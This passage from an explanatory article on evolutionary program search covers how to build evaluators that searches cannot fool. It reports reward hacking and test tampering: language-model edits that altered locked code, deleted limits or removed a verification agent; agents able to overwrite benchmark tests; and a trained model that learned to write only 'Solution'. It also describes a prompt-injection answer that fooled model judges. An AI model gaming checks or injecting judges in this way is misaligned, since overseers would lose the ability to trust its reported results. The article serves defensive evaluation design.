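Programs that keep whole chunks of 20 tokens can't always reach the exact number, so their contract is looser. It requires at least one position, no repeats, none out of range, and the same number of positions for every text in a batch. A program that keeps everything meets all of these conditions unless locked code also fixes the number of chunks. An upper limit would prevent this. For 4,096 tokens, the chunk method keeps 24 chunks, or 480 tokens, so a limit of 511 tokens (491 plus one chunk) would reject the exploit and still leave room for rounding.

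The other exploit modified code that the search was not supposed to edit. In a run planned for 1,500 iterations, comments marked the scoring formula as editable and left `select_tokens_to_keep` outside the marked block. Programs in this run had to discard 83% of the tokens.

| | Score in first stage | Score in second stage | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best program at iteration 1073 | 90.51 | 90.70 | 90.7 |
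| Best program at iteration 1264 | 96.06 | 95.61 | 95.7 |

The fitness function weights the first stage at 0.25 and the second at 0.75. The program from iteration 1073 scored within about half a point of the researchers' best program, which scores 91.2. The program from iteration 1264 matched the model with its full memory, because an edit had removed the same slice from the locked function. The search discarded the legitimate program, and a penalty of less than five points would not have changed the winner.

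Poudel and colleagues withdrew the result from iteration 1264 and instead reported the program from iteration 1073, which does not exploit the fitness function. They caution that this program may have been a lucky find, because two similar runs stalled before saving any results.

Their paper is inconsistent about why the evaluator accepted the exploit. According to one appendix, the exact-number rule already applied to this run, in which case the evaluator should have rejected the program. Another appendix attributes the acceptance to a rule that the evaluator did not enforce. The score fits the second explanation better, since a program that really discarded 83% of the tokens would be unlikely to match the full memory.

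### Locking part of a program

Many systems mark the editable part of a program with a comment at each end. In a typical example from Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables*, the search may change a function that tunes a model but not the code that prepares the data or makes the predictions. The locked part should include anything that defines the task, such as limits and input data.

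Comment markers alone don't stop the language model from editing locked code. In OpenEvolve, the model can return a piece of existing code and its replacement, and the system finds the old code in the file and replaces it. The version used in CacheCraft did this anywhere in the file, inside or outside the markers, and its default prompt didn't mention them. Besides the missing slice, one edit in the long CacheCraft run cut a locked data structure from 22 fields to 5.

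Poudel and colleagues recommend stating the rule in the prompt and enforcing it in the code that applies the edits, which would take about ten lines of code. A prompt may make violations rarer, but if one edit in 1,000 still breaks the rule, the chance of at least one violation in 1,500 edits is 78%. They drafted a stricter contract that closes the gap, but they report no results that use it, so its effect is untested.

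One way to enforce the rule is to rebuild every candidate from the evaluator's own copy of the file:

```
function build_candidate(edited_file, original_file):
    if edited_file does not contain exactly one marked block:
        return INVALID_EDIT
    if the text outside the block differs from original_file:
        return INVALID_EDIT
    block = text inside the marked block of edited_file
    return original_file with its marked block replaced by block
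```

The comparison in the second step lets the system report the problem to the language model and request another edit. ShinkaEvolve does this when an edit touches locked code. Rejecting an edit early also saves time. In CacheCraft, the model took about 30 seconds to write an edit, while the second stage of testing took five minutes or more.

Edits can change how locked code behaves without changing its text. In Python, code inside the editable block can redefine a locked function, and the program uses the new version if it comes later in the file. Google Cloud recommends comparing the locked text and also scanning the code, without running it, for commands such as `exec` and `setattr` that can bypass restrictions. A list of forbidden commands will always have gaps. For example, a program that can't import Python's file tools can still write a file through NumPy, a common numerical library.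 The selection step and other critical code should therefore run in the evaluator's separate process.

Hiding the locked code from the model is a weaker measure than enforcing the locks. By default, AlphaEvolve's prompts include only the editable block. Google Cloud recommends showing the whole program for complex structural changes, so that the prompt includes the code the model's edits have to work with. If the locks are enforced, the designer can show the whole program without letting the model change the locked code.

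The limits on what a search may change can also affect whether it exploits the fitness function. Cheng and colleagues tried to improve a team of language-model agents that write software together. Their fitness function counted failures in the team's work, including verification failures. The original team succeeded on 40% of the tasks in a separate benchmark. Two searches with tighter limits raised this to 47% and 53%. A third, which could also change the number and types of agents, avoided the penalty for verification failures by removing the agent responsible for verification, and success fell to 30%. The three searches also differed in other ways, so the looser limits may not explain the whole drop.

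Letting the search edit only a small part of the program doesn't necessarily lead to worse results. In CacheCraft, a 500-iteration run that could edit the selection code reached 73.4 when discarding 83% of the tokens. Another run of the same length, with only the scoring formula marked as editable, reached 90.1. The second run also began with a clearer list of the signals available to the formula, which may explain much of the improvement.

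### Small edits and whole-file rewrites

A language model can return a few changed lines or write the whole file again. Cheng and colleagues state that whole-file rewrites "significantly" increase how often exploits occur and how subtle they are, and give two examples.

In the first case, programs had to place language models on graphics processors with limited memory. A rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit. Checking the limit then raised an error, but the new code caught it and carried on, so the limit no longer applied. In the second case, programs had to find cheap routes for copying data between cloud regions. The model was only supposed to improve the function that finds a path, but a rewrite left some of the data unsent, which cut the apparent cost by 90%.

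The examples show that rewrites can produce serious exploits, but Cheng and colleagues don't count the exploits for either kind of edit or report an experiment that changes only the kind of edit. Their word "significantly" therefore doesn't refer to a statistical result.

Their explanation is that small edits can't reach code outside the editable block. The second CacheCraft exploit contradicts this, because it was a small edit to locked code, made with OpenEvolve, one of the systems Cheng and colleagues used. ShinkaEvolve, by contrast, allows whole-file rewrites but checks that the locked parts stay the same. If the memory limit in the first example was in a locked part, enforcing the lock would have protected it from either kind of edit.

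Small edits may still reduce the risk in other ways, because they are easier for a person to review and an exploit that needs several coordinated changes is less likely to appear in one step. But an exploit can be as small as removing a slice, which takes only a few characters. *LEVI* (2026), which describes another evolutionary system, offers small edits for a different reason, which is that rewriting a large program in full is wasteful. Its prompt asks for at most 5 to 20 lines per change.

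Cheng and colleagues recommend first removing any code the search doesn't need to change from the file, then starting with small edits and allowing rewrites when the search needs more variety. Removing the code is sensible even without a measured effect, because code that isn't in the file can't be rewritten by mistake.

The data for a better comparison may already exist. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs, some with small edits and some with whole-file rewrites, including the full source code of every program. Their main results don't compare exploits between the two groups. A researcher could rescore the programs with a stricter evaluator and count the exploits in each group, but would also have to check whether the locks were equally strong in both.

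## Testing the evaluator with worthless programs

Gates, locks and isolated environments can also contain mistakes. A designer can look for these mistakes before the search starts by submitting deliberately worthless programs, called null candidates, and checking that the evaluator fails them. Running a dozen null candidates usually takes minutes, whereas a fault that is still there when the search starts can spoil thousands of scores.

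### Weimer's three questions

Weimer recommends asking, for every test used in program repair, whether the empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes can pass it.

He gives two examples of bad tests. One passes any program that finishes within 10 seconds, including an empty program and one that crashes immediately. The other passes any program whose output doesn't contain a certain bad string. Empty and crashing programs pass this test because they print nothing. An infinite loop also passes if the evaluator eventually stops it and then searches its empty output.

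The question about crashes would have exposed the fault in GenProg's PHP experiments, where a crash counted as a passed test. PHP's test harness (the program that runs its tests) and the wrapper GenProg used to call it decoded the exit status differently. Testing either one alone might not have revealed the fault. A null candidate should therefore go through the whole evaluator, from compilation to the recorded score.

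The empty program would probably also have exposed the weak sorting tests at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Weimer notes that more tests led to a better repair, but extra tests help only if they check something new. For the input (3, 1, 3), each stricter check below rejects one worthless output and may accept another.

| What the test checks | Worthless output that still passes |
|---|---|
| Numbers in order | empty list |
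| Also the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Also only numbers that occur in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Also each number as often as in the input | none |

A null candidate can also be the original program with a feature removed. In one of its first trials, GenProg had to repair nullhttpd, a web server that attackers could take over through POST, the command browsers use to submit data. Five tests checked ordinary functions such as fetching a page, but none checked that POST still worked, so GenProg removed it. After the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a high-quality repair. A designer could have found the gap before running GenProg by deleting POST by hand and running the tests.

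### A full set of null candidates

The set below adds trivial outputs and simple forms of tampering to Weimer's three programs. As before, s₀ is the best score a trivial output can get.

| Null candidate | Expected verdict | Fault if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Empty program | Invalid: no output | Missing output counts as a match |
| Infinite loop, or endless sleep | Invalid: timeout | No time limit, or one that measures only processor time |
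| Program that always crashes | Invalid: crash | The evaluator misreads the exit status |
| Empty list or text | Invalid: length | The comparison ignores missing items |
| Constant output | Valid, at most s₀ | The scoring code is wrong, or a model judge accepts empty phrases |
| Mean of the references | Valid, at most s₀ | The scoring code or the value of s₀ is wrong |
| Copy of the input | Valid, at most s₀ | The designer forgot copying when calculating s₀ |
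| Every possible answer at once | Invalid: length | The evaluator only checks that the right answer occurs somewhere |
| Program that tries to copy the reference | Invalid: no output | The reference is within reach |
| NaN output | Invalid: not finite | The comparison lets NaN pass |
| Oversized list or number | Invalid: size | The scorer can run out of memory or overflow |
| Any program, after the designer removes the reference | Search stops without a score | The evaluator fails open |
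| Program that does nothing, run straight after a correct one | Invalid: no output | The evaluator scores a stale result from the earlier run |

If a worthless program produces a valid output, the designer should check that it scores at most s₀ and that the evaluator's score matches one calculated by hand. In the log example, a program that always returns 0 must score exactly −3, so any other score means the evaluator's code is wrong.

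A program can win with an oversized output that crashes its opponents. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student competition in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by making a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and forfeited. Submitting one such move before the competition would have exposed the problem.

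#### Programs that should pass

An evaluator that rejects everything would handle nearly all the null candidates correctly, so the set also needs a program that should pass. GenProg's developers added a similar "sanity check" early on. It checked that the original program compiled, passed the tests unrelated to the bug and failed the ones that reproduced it. Weimer reports that this check revealed a large fraction of their early difficulties in reproducing bugs.

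Some tests in real projects fail correct programs. Weimer found one that passes only before 31 December 2012. Another generates a random identifier that starts with 999 but checks that it starts with 9996 because of a typo. If the fourth digit is random, a correct program passes this test one time in ten.

Published benchmarks have the same problem. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks no longer worked because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's measured success rate on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues recommend supplying an automatic solver that shows each task can be completed.

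When nobody has a correct program, the designer can use a smaller version of the problem with a known solution. The designer can also test the scoring by sending the reference through the evaluator as if it were a candidate's output, though this doesn't test the steps that run the program.

#### When the search may start

The search may start when three conditions hold. Every null candidate must get its expected verdict on every test case, both when run alone and when run straight after a correct program. A correct program must get the top score each time. A partly correct program must score between the correct program and the baseline.

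After any wrong verdict, the designer should repair the evaluator and rerun the whole set, because a repair can create a new loophole. The designer should also rerun the set after any later change to the evaluator. Repeated runs also help find unreliable tests. If a test wrongly fails a correct program 10% of the time, 29 runs have a 95% chance of revealing the problem.

### Doing nothing on a published benchmark

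An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests, while an agent based on GPT-4o passes 35%. Zhu and colleagues trace the result to tasks that are meant to be impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's rules. On these tasks, the evaluator checks whether the booking database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that never read the request passes just as one that understood the rules does. The do-nothing agent passes only 6% of the retail tasks.

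Some other tasks in τ-bench count as solved if the agent's reply contains specific text from the database. These make up 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, and an agent that prints the entire database passes them. In WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, a language model grades some of the answers and accepts an empty reply when the expected answer is "N/A".

An agent that does nothing is right to leave a forbidden booking alone, just as the log counter that returns 0 is right about logs without errors. But these cases shouldn't count so much that doing nothing scores higher than a real attempt. The problem is obvious in the results for individual tasks, but hard to see in an overall score of 38%, which looks like that of a mediocre agent. The designer could require the agent to state which rule forbids the change, or reduce the share of impossible tasks.

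### Constant answers and model judges

A language-model judge needs its own null candidates, because nobody can calculate which constant output it will prefer. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* first tested constant outputs written to persuade, such as "Pick me!" and a paragraph praising its own accuracy. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with a version of GPT-4 as the judge, these won less than 1% of comparisons. A designer who tested only these would have wrongly concluded that the judge was safe.

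The winning constant response imitated the judge's prompt. It contained an instruction to ignore the answers above, then a fake instruction, "Output nothing", followed by two empty answers. The judge compared these instead of the real answers and, since they were identical, tended to choose the first, which carried the cheating program's label. The response had a win rate of 76.8% after AlpacaEval's adjustment for length. Adding a near-gibberish prefix, found by a random search of 384 steps, raised the win rate to 86.5%. The best verified real model at the time had a win rate of 57.5%.

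| Benchmark | Constant answer | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The search for the gibberish used instructions from a different, public collection, so keeping the benchmark's questions secret would not have helped. The effect depended on the judge. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, the imitation of the prompt won only 2.9% of comparisons, but a longer search against that judge raised the win rate to 95.4%. A null candidate's failure against one judge is therefore little evidence of how it would do against another.

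Two defences failed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. The first was to publish only reworded versions of the judge's prompt and keep the real one private. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, a constant developed on the reworded versions still had a 92.1% win rate under the real prompt. The second, a filter for text to which a language model assigns low probability, accepted the constant with the 76.8% win rate. AlpacaEval also adjusts for length to stop long answers from winning unfairly. This adjustment helped the short constant, whose unadjusted win rate after the search was 76.9%.

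Later work has had more success with judges that compare an answer with a reference. Zhao and colleagues retrained two such judges and tested them with their ten worthless answers on five sets of questions. The judges accepted these answers 0.1% and 0.8% of the time on average, while Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger general model, accepted them 66.8% of the time. None of the ten appeared in the training examples, so the judges had learned more than a list of strings to reject. Their highest acceptance rate for a single answer on one set was still 5.4%.

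Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 87.6% to 0% on primary-school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. The fake prompt that fooled the GPT-4 judge is a different attack, and neither remedy addresses it.

Zhao and colleagues found that the highest acceptance rates for such worthless answers were 53.6% for GPT-4o and 57.7% for Claude 4, but over 90% for Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, is misleading about GPT-4o and Claude 4 because it includes them among models with reported rates of 80–90%.

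The rates also vary between tasks. Claude 4 never accepted a blank space on mixed-subject questions, but accepted it on 57.7% of high-school mathematics problems. The designer should therefore test the null candidates on the task the search will use, with the same judge and prompt, and include a candidate that imitates the prompt.

### Planting known exploits

Null candidates are deliberately simple, so a designer can run a harder test by planting working exploits in otherwise ordinary programs and counting how many the evaluator catches. These exploits could include deleting the program's reference, returning old graphics memory, removing a slice from locked code and replacing the function that calculates distances. The evaluator catches an exploit if it rejects the program, stops the search or gives the program no more than the score it would earn without the exploit.

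Each exploit should first succeed against a copy of the evaluator with the relevant protection switched off. Otherwise, the evaluator may seem to catch an exploit that never worked.

Suppose the evaluator catches all 30 of 30 planted exploits. If its true miss rate is m and the exploits are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − m)^30. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

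m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

An evaluator that catches all 30 exploits could thus still have a true miss rate of almost one in ten. With a single miss, the limit would be about 15%. A search may come across several kinds of exploit, so the last column of the table gives the chance that at least one of ten gets through if the true miss rate is at the limit.

| Planted exploits, none missed | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence | Chance that at least one of ten others gets through |
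|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Independence is hard to achieve. If the 30 exploits are six kinds with five variants each, and the evaluator catches either all the variants of a kind or none of them, the test has only six independent results. The limit then rises to 39%, and writing more variants of the deletion exploit would barely lower it.

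The calculation also applies only to exploits like the planted ones. The designer plants exploits they can think of, and they probably built the evaluator with the same ones in mind. A search isn't biased toward those exploits, so it can find others.

### Letting others attack the evaluator

People who didn't build the evaluator may think of other exploits. They should get its source code, a time limit and a clear goal, such as scoring above s₀ with a program that ignores its input. A language model can also look for exploits cheaply, and this is a realistic test if a similar model will write the mutations.

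Zhu and colleagues found such a weakness in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs. Its tests were in a password-protected ZIP archive that the agent could reach. The password prevented the agent from reading the tests, but not from listing their names and overwriting them. An agent could replace every test with one that only checks that 1 equals 1, and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

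They also helped to correct CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable websites. One kind of attack makes a database pause by sending it the command SLEEP, and the evaluator only checked whether that word appeared in the database's log. Agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, which inflated the results by 32.5 percentage points. In trial runs, agents succeeded at one type of attack every time, which revealed another fault. The attack was supposed to make the website contact a forbidden server, but the agents could contact the server themselves.

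Two teams that search for exploits independently can give a rough estimate of how many exploits remain undiscovered. If one team finds *a* exploits, the other finds *b*, and *c* of these were found by both, the estimated total is *ab/c*. For example, if the teams find eight and six, with four in common, they have found ten different exploits out of an estimated 12, so about two remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

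### Running a search to break the evaluator

A designer can also use evolutionary search to look for exploits in the evaluator. A short trial of the normal search is inefficient because it will probably not find a rare exploit. The designer can instead make the task impossible to solve legitimately, so that the whole search goes toward finding exploits.

The designer can give the candidates random noise instead of the real input, while the evaluator keeps the real references. A program can then do better than a trivial output only by luck or by exploiting the evaluator, so a score clearly above s₀ points to an exploit. The designer should change the test cases in every generation, or the search can learn the answers from the scores alone. The random search against AlpacaEval was similar because it used a constant answer, which cannot depend on the instruction.

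Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness of model judges through an accidental attack of this kind. They were training a language model with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge when the trained model's answers suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had learned to write only an opening such as "Solution", which the judge kept rewarding. They later searched for more worthless answers among phrases whose embeddings were similar to those of the known ones. One of these, "mental process", fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of the arithmetic problems.

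#### Feldt's aircraft brake

The software engineer Robert Feldt had a similar surprise in 1997, when he evolved programs to stop aircraft with a cable. The aircraft hooks onto the cable, and the program controls the brakes on the two drums that hold the cable's ends. Lehman and colleagues, who include Feldt, report that he expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

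Feldt found no fault in the search, so he suspected the simulator. Some programs braked so hard that the calculated force was too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero. A force of zero meant no strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, so these programs got perfect scores even though they would have been disastrous in reality.

A 16-bit counter, for example, can hold numbers up to 65,535, so it stores 65,536 as 0. Lehman and colleagues call the fault a floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point numbers become infinite when they get too large. Rolling over is typical of integers, so the simulator may have converted the force to an integer.

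Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, describes the experiment in detail but doesn't mention the overflow. The published runs show no sign of it either. The best of 80 evolved programs failed 392 of 10,000 test cases, whereas the early results were suspiciously perfect. Feldt warns that the evaluation environment must be free of errors because every program depends on it, which makes it a "single point of failure".

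A null candidate that always brakes with full force might have exposed the fault, and a physical calculation would have. In the published version, aircraft have up to 88.1 million joules of energy and must stop within 335 metres. Ignoring air resistance, stopping an aircraft with the maximum energy takes an average force of at least 88,100,000/335, or about 263,000 newtons. Any result that shows a stopped aircraft and no force must be wrong.

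#### Evolution as a debugger

In another case from the 1990s, Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues tried to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. Their fitness function was a standard criterion in geology, based on how the waves line up. Lehman and colleagues recount that the search found structures with very high scores, but an expert rejected them as absurd, chaotic piles of angular rocks. Schoenauer's group published the case in 1999 and described evolutionary algorithms as debuggers for fitness functions.

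The geological case needed an expert because the code worked as intended. A search can show that nonsense can score highly, but someone still has to recognise it as nonsense.

Evolved programs can also reveal questionable requirements. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, analysed 400 evolved brake programs. None exceeded the limit on the cable's strength, which suggested that a cheaper cable might be enough. Many failures clustered around a few combinations of weight and speed, because the requirements specified the maximum force on the hook only at certain points. Feldt proposed asking the client whether this was what they wanted.

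One such search is rarely enough. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and used a well-tested energy model as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search found low energies by violating a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration, with at least one fault still in the model.

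## Testing on cases the search has not seen

An evaluator may reject every null candidate and still select a program that works only on the cases the search used, such as the false divisor program that always prints its second input. To catch such programs, the designer has to withhold some cases from the search and test the finished program on them.

### Three sets of cases

The safest approach is to divide the cases into three sets: search cases for selecting programs during evolution, validation cases for choosing which saved program to keep, and final cases for measuring how good that program is.

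```
divide the cases into SEARCH, VALIDATION and FINAL
run the search, scoring candidates on SEARCH only
save the best candidate every few generations
chosen = the saved candidate that scores highest on VALIDATION
freeze chosen and the evaluator
score chosen on FINAL once, and report the result
```

The validation cases are necessary because the program with the highest search score often fits the search cases too closely. They can also show that evolution produced no improvement. *VERSE* (2026) describes experiments in improving harnesses for language models. One version of the optimiser, which didn't verify its edits, never produced a program that beat the starting one on the validation tasks, so the selection step returned the starting program.

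If the designer adjusts the search after seeing the score on the final cases, those cases have become validation cases and no longer give an unbiased estimate, so the designer needs new ones. *Code-to-Harness* (2026) describes a procedure that prevents this. An evolved program first has to pass a check on freshly generated cases, and a program that fails stays on record but goes no further. The researchers then freeze the programs that passed before running the final test, so that nothing can change in response to the result.

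A random division can put near-copies of a case in different sets, which makes the final test too easy. Cases from the same source should therefore stay in the same set. A second final test set can show whether a program works on a different kind of case. The *VERSE* experiments used 108 Python programming tasks for the main test and 107 newer tasks in five languages for the second.

The language model that writes the edits shouldn't see the validation or final cases either, because their text can end up in the program. In *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026), some models could read the questions used to score candidates. Their code contained phrases from 168 of these questions, compared with about 108 expected by chance. Code from models without access contained phrases from 26, compared with an expected 27. Most of the quotations were in comments and documentation, and only four were in working code,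 so they were mostly notes rather than stored answers.

### How repeated looks use up a held-out set

Suppose 50 programs all have a true accuracy of 86%, and a designer tests each on the same 200 cases. Their scores will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) puts the expected top score at 91.2%. In its simulated example, the top-scoring program scored 92.0% on the reused cases and 86.0% on 200 unused ones.

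The problem gets slowly worse as the number of programs grows. With 1,000 programs instead of 50, the best score would be about 93%. Adding cases reduces the problem, because the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases.

This calculation assumes that the programs don't depend on earlier scores. A search that responds to each score learns much faster. Suppose an evaluator scores answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and returns only the number of correct answers. A search can start with "no" for every question, change one answer at a time, and keep each change that raises the score. After at most 101 scores, it has all 100 correct answers. Mutation and selection work in much the same way, but less efficiently.

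The designer can slow this down by checking the validation scores less often or by rounding them so that a single changed answer usually doesn't alter the reported score. The *VERSE* experiments used the validation tasks both to guide later edits and to choose the final program, so validation accuracy could overstate test accuracy. The size of the possible gap depends on how much the feedback reveals about the validation set.

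*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of self-improving systems, lists several examples in which scores on the cases used during the search diverged from scores on other cases. In one study, a program scored 92.8 on the cases it had evolved on but averaged 40.3 on other kinds of task, close to its score before evolution. In another, validation accuracy kept rising while held-out accuracy did not.

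### A worked example

Suppose a designer has 400 cases and uses 100 for the search, 100 for validation and 200 for the final test. The search saves four programs.

| Generation | Search cases solved | Validation cases solved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 62% |
| 20 | 75% | 70% |
| 40 | 86% | 73% |
| 80 | 97% | 66% |

Both scores rise until generation 40. After that, the score on the search's own cases rises 11 points and the score on the validation cases falls 7. A fall of 7 points on 100 cases could be chance, but the final gap of 31 points between the two columns is too large to be chance. The designer chooses the program from generation 40, which solves 138 of the 200 final cases, or 69%.

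For a program that solves a share p of n cases, an approximate 95% interval for its true success rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In this example, the interval is 69% ± 6.4 points, or about 63% to 75%. The validation score of 73% is inside it, and the search score of 86% is well outside. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. With 30 final cases the margin would be about 17 points, and with 1,000 it would be about 3.

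The formula fails for a perfect score, because it gives a margin of zero. A program that solves all 200 cases could still fail on about 1.5% of new ones, by the same calculation as for the planted exploits.

A designer who wants to know whether evolution helped should run the starting program on the final cases at the same time. Suppose the starting program solves 124 of them, or 62%. Because both programs ran on the same cases, only the cases where they disagree matter to the comparison. If the evolved program alone solves 24 cases and the starting program alone solves 10, the difference is 7 ± 5.6 points, and the improvement is probably real. Treating the two results as separate samples would give 7 ± 9 points, which could be chance.

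These intervals describe one finished program, and another run of the same search may produce a much better or worse one. *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) therefore ran every setting ten times and scored the winner of each run once on separate cases. It also cites an audit of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which reported how much results varied between sessions on a sealed test set. The held-out sets in *Lineage Is Memory* contain only 12 to 72 cases per task. Ten runs scored on the same cases show how much the search varies, but not how its programs would do on different cases.

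### Repairs that passed their tests

Program repair provides the best evidence on how often programs that pass their tests are wrong. For the nullhttpd web server, Weimer reports that adding one more test was enough to produce a high-quality repair instead of one that removed POST support.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, give reasons to doubt that adding tests usually works so well. They reran the published patches (changes to a program's code) from GenProg and two related systems on the tests those patches had supposedly passed.

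| System | Patches examined | Passed the tests | Correct | Passed but only deleted functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

The last column counts patches equivalent to deleting a single statement or block, or to inserting a single return or exit. A few of these patches may also be correct, since deletion is sometimes the right repair.

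The numbers in this table fall for two reasons. Most of GenProg's 414 patches failed their own tests, because the original evaluator had accepted wrong outputs. Of the 110 that passed, only 5 were correct, because the tests covered too little. Typically, one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used, so a patch could pass by deleting the feature. One such patch removed a check for oversized numbers from an image library and reopened a security hole that let attackers run their own code.

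RSRepair makes random changes without breeding from the best candidates, and its patches had the same weakness, so evolution is not the cause. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that can do little except remove functionality. Kali found passing patches for 27 of 105 bugs and correct patches for 3, while GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct patches for 2. A search restricted to deletion is therefore a useful baseline for any repair system.

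They then corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. Better tests can reject a wrong program, but they can't help a search find a correct one outside its search space. Another system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have reached correct patches for only 3 of those.

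Qi and colleagues also re-examined 11 bugs from GenProg's first two papers and judged the patches correct only for two examples of fewer than 30 lines. This seems to conflict with Weimer's account of a good repair to nullhttpd, a much larger program, unless Qi and colleagues examined a different patch.

#### Checking repairs against a specification

Even a larger test suite can still miss errors, so Zemín, Gutiérrez Brida and colleagues, in *An Analysis of the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, checked patches against formal specifications instead. A formal specification states what must be true of the output for every permitted input. For the median of three numbers, for example, it defines the correct answer for every possible triple. They used the tool Pex to search for an input that made each patched program violate its specification.

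GenProg was run on 1,143 faulty programs that students had written for six small exercises. It produced 281 patches that passed the instructors' tests, but only 18 (6.4%) passed the check with Pex. Pex can miss errors, so some of the 18 may also be wrong. Eight of the 18 only corrected the handling of input and output text.

The share of correct patches is close to the 4.5% (5 of 110) that Qi and colleagues found in large programs by other methods. Zemín and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier paper on the same exercises, which reported that GenProg's patches passed 68.7% of independent tests. Both figures can be right, because a program can pass most tests and still be wrong. An average over held-out tests gives such programs partial credit, so the designer should also report how many programs pass every test.

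### Search statistics written into the program

LLM-driven program evolution can also overfit in a way that looks more deliberate, by storing facts about the search cases in the program. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses for a language model that writes missing code in existing C and C++ projects. A task counts as solved if the code works and blocks a known attack. They used 30 tasks for the search, 30 held-out tasks with the same types of crash, and 30 with types that didn't occur in the search.

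| System | Search tasks | Held out, familiar crashes | Held out, new crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 46.7% | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| DGM | 60.0% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Harmony Harness | 76.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% |

Yu and colleagues ran an earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), for comparison. Several of its programs had the search tasks' crash statistics built in. One assumed that every bug was a read beyond the end of a block of memory, reached through the text-decoding code. Another contained a series of fixes that all assumed a write beyond the end. These guesses were right often enough on the search tasks for DGM to keep the programs. DGM gained 13 points on those tasks but scored one task below the starting harness on new crash types.

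That last difference is far too small to show that DGM did harm, since the margin of error for a score on 30 tasks is about 17 points. The gain for Harmony Harness on new crash types is 30 ± 24 points, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Each score is an average of three runs, but averaging doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few tasks.

A different system, a variant of Harmony Harness, scored 100% on the search tasks for function, for security and for both together. The model that wrote its edits could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any new program that passed at least as many functional tests as its parent. When Yu and colleagues inspected the code that the winning harness had produced, they found that it wasn't secure. They report no held-out score for this variant, so the size of the drop is unknown.

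The researchers did not see built-in crash statistics in their own runs, and they credit this to an editing step that moves task-specific code out of the general part of the harness. They tested this step directly on six of the search tasks, where it improved the best result by one task in each of two comparisons. Because these tasks were part of the search, the test can't show that the step helps on new tasks.

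Results on another benchmark, CWEval, are a better sign of general improvement. A harness that Harmony Harness evolved elsewhere solved 87.4% of CWEval's 357 tasks in five languages without further changes. The same model with an ordinary coding harness solved 73.1%.

### When the test is predictable

New cases don't help if they share a pattern that the search can exploit. In an experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, the experimenters randomly changed which objects were poisonous in every generation so that the networks would have to learn during their lifetimes. But food and poison always alternated, so a network only had to refuse the next object after a reward and eat the next one after a punishment.

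The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they could sense. They would have scored excellently on a held-out test with new objects in the same alternating order. Randomising the order solved the problem, because a rule that relies on alternation is right only half the time when equal amounts of food and poison appear in random order.

The order of the cases can matter in ordinary software too. *SEIS* (2026) describes evolved programs that run language models. One program reused stored information to save preparation work and passed repeated speed tests on a single fixed prompt. When it received a series of different requests, the stored information could be out of date, and the program could hang.

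#### Ofria's digital organisms

The computer scientist Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for space. An organism that performed certain computing tasks ran faster and so produced more copies. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with frequent mutations, so he needed to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He had to change his test twice before it worked.

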